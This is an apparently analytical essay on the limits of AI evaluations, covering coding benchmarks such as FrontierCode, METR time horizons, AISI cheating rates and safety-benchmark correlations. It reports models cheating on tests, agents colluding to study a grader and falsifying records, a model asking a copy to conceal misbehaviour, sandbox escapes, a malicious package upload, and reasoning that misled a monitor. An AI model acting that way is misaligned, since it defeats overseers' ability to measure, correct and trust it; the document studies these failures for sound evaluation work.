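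A coding benchmark ends when the tests pass, but programmers may have to maintain the code for years. Project size matters too. The data company Snowflake built a private benchmark from 65 of its own code changes because its main code base has 63,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in a typical SWE-bench project. According to Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, AI agents passed 80% of attempts at changes in Java alone, but 55% when the change also involved C++.

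The AI coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to test more of this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down what would make them accept or refuse a change. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and the model has to infer the rest from the code and the project's guidelines. The model must also write its own tests, which the grader runs on the old, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code has not caught the bug.

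One FrontierCode task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. For now, the output is the same as if every line used the function, but if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. FrontierCode fails this solution, which an ordinary test of the output would pass.

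Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, with larger changes and stricter criteria. Eight models that had scored between 44% and 55% on the previous version scored between 18% and 46% on the new one, with Claude Opus 5.5 still first and GPT-6 Astra second. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 49.1%, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*.

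Fable 5.2's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as style. Since no solution can score above 100%, Fable 5.2 must have met every blocking criterion in at least 49.1% of its attempts. If its acceptable solutions scored 80% on average, about 61% of its attempts were acceptable.

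FrontierCode is still a proxy. Maintainers wrote the criteria, but programs and an AI judge apply them, whereas in METR's study maintainers read each answer. The criteria may also be stricter than real reviews. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle problems in the merged code, so some of the original programmers' changes might fail. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes. Without a comparable human figure for FrontierCode, it's unclear how far the model, at 49.1%, is from a good contributor.

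Testing for unstated requirements again risks expecting a model to infer too much. Cognition says its criteria cover only what a model can be expected to infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place where it occurs. That is reasonable, but the SWE-bench audits showed how easily test writers overestimate what an outsider could infer. Even FrontierCode judges a change on the day the model writes it, so it can't measure whether the change causes trouble two years later.

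### When tests understate what a model can do

Benchmark scores can also be too low. A model that fails on its only attempt might succeed after a reviewer points out the mistake, and many of the changes in METR's study seem to have needed only that kind of feedback. Snowflake let each agent try every task three times, and the best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once.

Low spending limits can also make benchmarks understate what models can do. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that coding benchmarks often limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks for the same work. Epoch AI and METR built a benchmark, MirrorCode, in which models recreate whole programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI allows up to seven days per attempt on its leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000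 lines in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original during training, but either way it would have failed under a $10 limit.

Extra attempts and bigger budgets help most when someone can easily recognise a right answer. In MirrorCode, models can aim to match the original program's output exactly, and Snowflake's hidden tests identified the successful attempts. A programmer with three different fixes and no such tests has to read all three. If each takes 15 minutes to read, that takes 45 minutes, compared with an hour to write the fix by hand.

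## When the tested model exploits the test or recognises it

A model can only answer questions on a multiple-choice test, but on many coding and hacking tests it works as an agent, running commands and reading files for hours, sometimes with internet access. It can use those tools to look for the answers or the grader instead of doing the task. This is adversarial Goodhart with the model as the second party. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which can distort the result even if the model breaks no rules.

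### The time horizon

The largest known distortion of this kind affected METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

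chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and never solved another third. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

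METR's time-horizon measure is weakest for long tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

A few tasks can also shift the curve a lot. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes even though it solved almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. It solved none of those lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Cheating on a few long tasks can push the curve up in the same way.

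### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol got information about hidden tests or found hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it marked those runs.

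| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR estimated that the best models' time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the difference between the first and last rows equals about 20 months of progress.

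A made-up example shows how a marking rule can matter this much. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, solving 20 honestly, failing 15 and passing 25 by cheating. If shorter tasks have already fixed the steepness *b*, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success raised to the power 1/*b*.

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate | Horizon if *b* = 1 | Horizon if *b* = 0.5 |
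|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 33% | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Nothing | 57% | 21 hours | 28 hours |
| Successes | 75% | 48 hours | 144 hours |

The success rate slightly more than doubles from top to bottom, while the horizon grows 6-fold with the steeper curve and 36-fold with the flatter one. Cheating can raise a success rate to 100% at most, but the time horizon has no upper limit.

METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures skill at beating the test as well as at the work. Dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. It also gives too high a figure if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are then the ones it found easier. The right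 figure depends on what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat, which can't be determined from the runs.

METR still had to say whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than a working test would have provided. The scores came from the model's developer, and the same habit of cheating could have affected them. The trend is a reasonable starting guess, but new models are tested partly to find out whether they depart from it.

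### How often models cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured cheating more systematically in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). Models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task had rules about which systems and methods were allowed, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the record of each run, including the model's reasoning where AISI had access to it, and flagged attempts to break the rules.

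All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The rates showed no clear link with capability, and AISI thinks they depend heavily on how each developer trained its model. The rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

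These are also rates of attempted cheating, and many of the attempts may have failed. AISI's staff read the records before publishing any capability result, and as far as they know, successful cheating has not inflated any of those results. If every attempt had worked and gone unnoticed, GPT-5.4's pass rate could have been up to 14 points too high.

Asking the models would not have replaced this checking. When AISI asked about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant step in 87%. AISI says some models may have misunderstood the rules, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then do it.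 METR (2025) had reported that earlier models knew users wouldn't want them to cheat and cheated anyway.

### Agents that studied their grader

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to get the answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

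Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the correct answers. But they believed, from reading about the benchmark, that the scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they didn't use it and instead worked on making a forbidden solution look legitimate. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the answers alone would have passed.

Reading records of what a model did is a less reliable way to catch cheating when the model expects that check, and these agents expected it and worked on ways around it. About 7% of the records METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the falsifications were small-scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

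The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long records, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The overall findings about the motives of the agents under investigation are probably sound, because they draw on more than 70,000 messages and files as well as those agents' reasoning, but the exact percentages are less certain.

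### Detecting evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. The simplest way to detect it is to search the model's reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that tells test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity as it reads them. If the probe works on new prompts, the information is present inside the model, even if the model never mentions it. A third method is steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken that internal signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

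*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies all three to six open models and finds that they don't match. In one family of models, the internal signal was present before any chatbot training, grew when the developers trained the model on example answers, and then levelled off, but the effect of steering grew at every stage. A probe can therefore give the same reading for two versions of a model that differ in how much the signal affects their behaviour.

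*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that the signal of evaluation awareness gets stronger with model size across 15 models. This could be because test prompts often have a recognisable style and larger models are better at recognising most things. The result doesn't show that larger models behave differently when tested.

Developers' own figures are also hard to interpret. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of the records from the main behavioural tests. The model also mentioned testing about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this increase mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, so a model can mention testing more often without being much more aware of it.

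A model can also say less often that it is being tested without becoming less aware of tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the safety group Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to say that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledged that the newer model might notice tests less often, or might notice them and not say so. METR saw the same model reason a good deal about its test environment, which gives some reason to suspect the second explanation.

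Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's responses had identified all three basic scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in reality.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

Experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested are the best way to find out if that belief affects its behaviour, and their results differ. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described removing the reasoning in which a model recognised a test. Covert misbehaviour then increased, so the original test had made the model look better than it was.

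In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used steering to change how aware a Llama model with 49 billion parameters was of being tested. Suppressing this awareness barely moved the model's score for self-preservation bias, while strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model apparently behaved better when it was more aware of being tested, but its normal level of awareness was too low to affect the original score. Steering can also disturb other parts of a model's processing, so neither experiment perfectly isolates the effect of believing it is being tested.

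A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic examined four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated.

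Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise real evidence, but had stopped doing so once it was committed to a plan.

Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model settled on that plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A researcher who counted the model's remarks about realism would have wrongly expected its behaviour to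 change by a similar amount.

The behaviour of a second model, which Anthropic had not released, depended more on whether it believed the situation was real. Near the end of its run, it recognised a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when the statement was that the internet was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

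In July, Anthropic explained that Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Automatic monitors can also rely too heavily on what a model writes. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because the reasoning described a simulation and the monitor therefore classified the actions as harmless.

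Awareness can therefore bias a safety test in either direction. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being watched will look too safe, while one that does harm because it thinks nothing is real may look too dangerous. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a true simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In all of those harmful runs, the models seemed to believe, correctly this time, that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic doesn't know how well these rates predict behaviour in the real world, but after the incidents, a model's belief that it was only being tested is little reassurance.

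### How much of the rate comes from the test?

A developer whose model has a high cheating rate can argue that the test provoked the cheating. METR agrees that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and the effect was large in Anthropic's replays. Mythos 5 never stopped when it had no reminder about which systems were off limits. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. For Opus 4.7, a firm note that access was prohibited cut the share of replays in which it touched the real company's system from 69% to zero.

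Impossible tasks also seem to contribute to misbehaviour. The most extreme cheating AISI described in July came from a model facing a task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable. Weeks later, AISI's *Incident Report* described 10 of 122 runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

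The test can even change which model looks worst. Anthropic also measured how often models tried to escape a sandbox, the closed environment a model runs in, on tasks they could not complete from inside it.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking scenario | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
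| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 looks slightly safer than Mythos 5.1 in the first column and far more dangerous in the second. Rankings of image classifiers changed very little when the dataset changed, but these two tests give no reason to expect rankings by misbehaviour to be as stable.

So the reply is right that a single cheating rate does not describe a model in general. But the model still matters, because some of the five models in the table misbehaved far more than others in the same kinds of scenario. The reply also doesn't make a capability score valid, since METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would be just as unusable if the wording of the tasks had caused all the cheating.

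*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* suggests that when a test set-up triggers bad behaviour, whether to blame the model depends partly on how feasible it is to build a set-up without the problem. This is sensible for quirks that occur only in laboratories, but people who use agents at work also give them impossible tasks and forget to say what is off limits. An evaluator who removes those conditions will get a lower cheating rate but learn less about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

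## What safety evaluations can and cannot show about how safe a system is

A safety test can prove that a system has a fault, but not that it has none. If a model gives even one tester working instructions for a nerve agent, the test has shown that the model can produce them, while a thousand refusals show only that those thousand attempts didn't work. A failure can also mislead, for instance when a faulty prompt provoked it, but people can investigate it afterward, which they can't do with a failure that the test never produced.

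### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden flaw before testing, and a test detects 90% of such flaws with no false alarms. Out of 100 such models, 80 are sound and pass, 18 are flawed and fail, and 2 are flawed and pass. So 2 of the 82 models that pass, or about 2%, are flawed. If the test detects only 30% of flaws, 14 flawed models pass along with the 80 sound ones, so a passing model has about a 15% chance of being flawed, even though a developer could announce the result in the same words.

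Adding tests helps a lot if they miss different flaws. Passing ten independent tests that each detect 30% of flaws would leave about a 0.7% chance that the system is flawed. But tests of behaviour can share a weakness. A flawed model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test could pass all ten, in which case ten passes are little better evidence of safety than one.

The detection rate matters most, and it is usually unknown. Developers can estimate it by training flawed models on purpose and checking whether the tests catch them, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with deliberately bad training as one of four arguments that its models are unlikely to be severely misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The others are its experience with earlier models, the way it trained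 the current ones, and its tests of their behaviour. Together, the four arguments are stronger evidence than a single test, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet, and found three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on AI agents and missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic found that set while gathering records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but it still depends on the scan detecting the signs of a break-in.

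Rare failures are hard to rule out because doing so takes a very large sample. Suppose a model handles 10,000 test requests without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.03% would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.9997 to the power 10,000 is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore shows only that the true rate is no higher than about 0.03%. If 1.2 billion users each made one request, a 0.03% rate would produce about 360,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one expected failure would take about 3.6 billion trials without a failure.

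This calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of real ones, but attackers choose their requests and can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 0.95 for resisting a single attempt and 0.37 for resisting 100.

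### Retraining until the model passes

When a model fails a safety test, its developer usually changes the model and tests it again. This is a good use of the test, but it makes the eventual pass weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose 20 of 100 models are flawed, and a test that detects 90% of flaws catches 18 of them. If retraining removes the flaw in 9 of those models but only stops the other 9 from showing it on this test, all 100 models will now pass and 11 will still be flawed: the 2 the test missed and 9 of the retrained ones.

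Testing and retraining still cut the risk of a flaw from 20% to 11%. But it is now far too optimistic to assume that a pass leaves only about a 2% chance of a flaw, and for a model that failed the first time, the chance is 50%. If the developer had discarded the failed models and trained new ones without using the test results, the chance of a flaw after a pass would have stayed at 2%. A pass becomes less reliable because the changes target the test, and the more closely they target it, the larger the share of flaws that retraining hides.

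METR applied similar reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated openly, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these faults were so visible, because a company that catches them would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection.

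Visible faults can become rarer because the model has fewer faults or because the tests detect a smaller share of them, and the count alone can't distinguish the two. Knowing how the developer reduced the count helps. METR credits OpenAI for not training the model's written reasoning to look innocent, because that would have pushed the model to hide its intentions. METR also says that tests before release can't determine which explanation is right, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

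Anthropic's November 2026 models are an example. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

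Some of the improvement is probably real. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced less suspicion and scored almost as well, at 3.3%, so a low rate doesn't seem to require unusual suspicion. Relying on any one test can be misleading, though. Mythos 5.1 had a rate of 21% on this test but never tried to leave in the other sandbox test that Anthropic reported in September.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened with the models of the time. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

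Researchers used principal component analysis to reduce 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks to a single capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

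| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resists automated jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
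| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, so a company could improve them just by training a larger model. On some of the others, more capable models scored worse because they were more sycophantic or answered more questions about weapons correctly.

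A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, that is good for their users. But the correlation makes a higher TruthfulQA score poor evidence of any special effort on safety, and Ren and colleagues add that researchers might do better to work on problems that making models larger won't solve. Their concern about misuse was also justified. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes one set of questions only as a comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on that set as a safety measure, although their correlation with capability was 0.77.

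Sometimes the scoring rule makes a score track something other than its intended target. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, which is worse than the 0.06 of a badly calibrated model that always states 85% and is right 95% of the time. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration error measured separately.

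Later work suggests that the safety benchmarks that don't track capability don't measure one common thing, so keeping only those benchmarks would not give a single measure of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren's data and found mostly very low correlations among them, except between the three jailbreak tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena scores, so more capable models were barely safer, at least on that test.

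Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked whether a developer could substitute one safety benchmark for another when choosing a model to run as an agent. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, where models judge records of agents' actions, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it isn't capable enough to complete the task.

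A program that labels every record unsafe can outscore some real models on R-Judge's headline measure. That measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that flags everything scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

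Some of the correlations Wang and colleagues first found shrank when they tested more models, which is a good reason to distrust small studies in this area. Two of the benchmarks showed a strong trade-off across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. Their finding that more capable models behaved worse in fictional blackmail scenarios also weakened, from a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. Similar caution applies to Ren's results, which cover 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

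### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

Reporting a risk requires saying how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that most omit both.

In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 81% test only for risks that are already understood, such as known jailbreaks, and just two test for unanticipated failures. In 79%, the main result is a pass rate, which counts a rude joke and a bomb recipe equally. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels. Most also test single replies, although people use these systems in long conversations.

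Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. Three are about coverage, including listing what each benchmark leaves out and doing more open-ended searches for new failures. Three are about estimating likelihood, severity and uncertainty. The rest are about measurement, such as defining the harm, recording the exact model version, using realistic requests, and revising the test with the people it affects.

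They illustrate likelihood by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations, using Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, as the example.

| Type of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
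| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column differs from the paper for violence and sexual content because the paper's printed results, 11,500 and 1,200 per million, don't follow from the formula. Correcting them reverses which of the two looks like the bigger problem. The main point still holds, since categories whose refusal rates all look high can differ in exposure by a factor of several hundred. But frequency alone is a bad guide, because requests for help with a biological weapon are extremely rare and one success could outweigh everything in the table.

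Including exposure also makes a harm estimate depend on how many people use the system. Yu and colleagues estimated the harm from poor answers to American teenagers who had injured themselves in suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated potential harm was roughly a third lower than Claude Sonnet 5's. The total is more useful to a health official deciding which company to call first, while the figure per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

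### Do benchmarks and reward models fail in the same way?

*EvalSafetyGap* mainly argues that misleading benchmarks and misaligned models are versions of one problem. In both cases, a developer optimises a proxy, either a benchmark score or a learned reward, and the proxy improves but the real target may not. If this is right, benchmarking and alignment researchers could use each other's evidence and remedies.

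Picking the best of twenty models by benchmark score involves the same arithmetic as picking the best of twenty answers by reward. But so far, evidence about one only loosely predicts what happens with the other. When OpenAI's researchers optimised chatbots against reward models, quality rose, peaked and fell. A decade of competition on ImageNet inflated scores, but the models that did best on the old pictures generally did best on new ones too. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards its reward directly and repeatedly, while ImageNet scores mostly influenced which designs people kept. Benchmark competition and reward optimisation should become more alike as developers train models on tasks that use the same kind of grader as the benchmarks.

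Ulurmak and Kurban call their claim an organising hypothesis rather than a causal account, and say that a causal test would have to change the optimisation and measure both the proxy and an independent target. Their comparison of ten models doesn't do this. Capability scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, while scores for resisting 100 attacks ranged from 0.15 to 0.52. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.23, but with ten models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.75. Only two of the ten scores for resisting 100 attacks came directly from published results.

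They also write that if the proxy and target improved together, this would count against one application of the framework but not against the framework itself. The framework is therefore more of a checklist than a theory. It is a good checklist because researchers who use it have to name an independent measure of the target before they start optimising.

### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic already applies the safeguards for CB-1 to its strongest models.

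In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the evidence. Thirty-two participants with access to the model had 16 hours for one of two research exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria, and 27 of them said the work would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing it without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

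No stated rule turns these results into a yes or no, so the decision requires judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, shows how hard that judgement is. Two chemistry experts found the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average, but novices in a real laboratory had gained little from earlier models that also outscored the experts. Anthropic plans to drop a test on designing DNA because it doubts that a high score means the design would work.

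In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range linked to one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt a test, but both applied before anyone saw the score. A threshold is a weak constraint if a company can decide after a high score that the test doesn't count.

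Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the CB-2 threshold but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Each model does a little better than the last, and without a number fixed in advance, each improvement can look too small to matter. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, causing a sudden jump in capability, and he isn't convinced that tests like these would reveal the jump in advance.

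This doubt is strongest for jumps in capability that happen after testing. Tests before release have a fair chance of showing that a new model is suddenly much better. But Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.1 relied on weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas. A user might make up for those with better tools or by pairing the model with a skilled scientist, and there would be no new model to trigger a new test. Anthropic's August risk report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

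It can be hard to tell whether a system has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is a number. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of its AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times for a later internal model, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so the estimate was below the threshold but the interval included it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The day after release, the company stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. In the same filing, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

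### Is there a scale for distance from safety?

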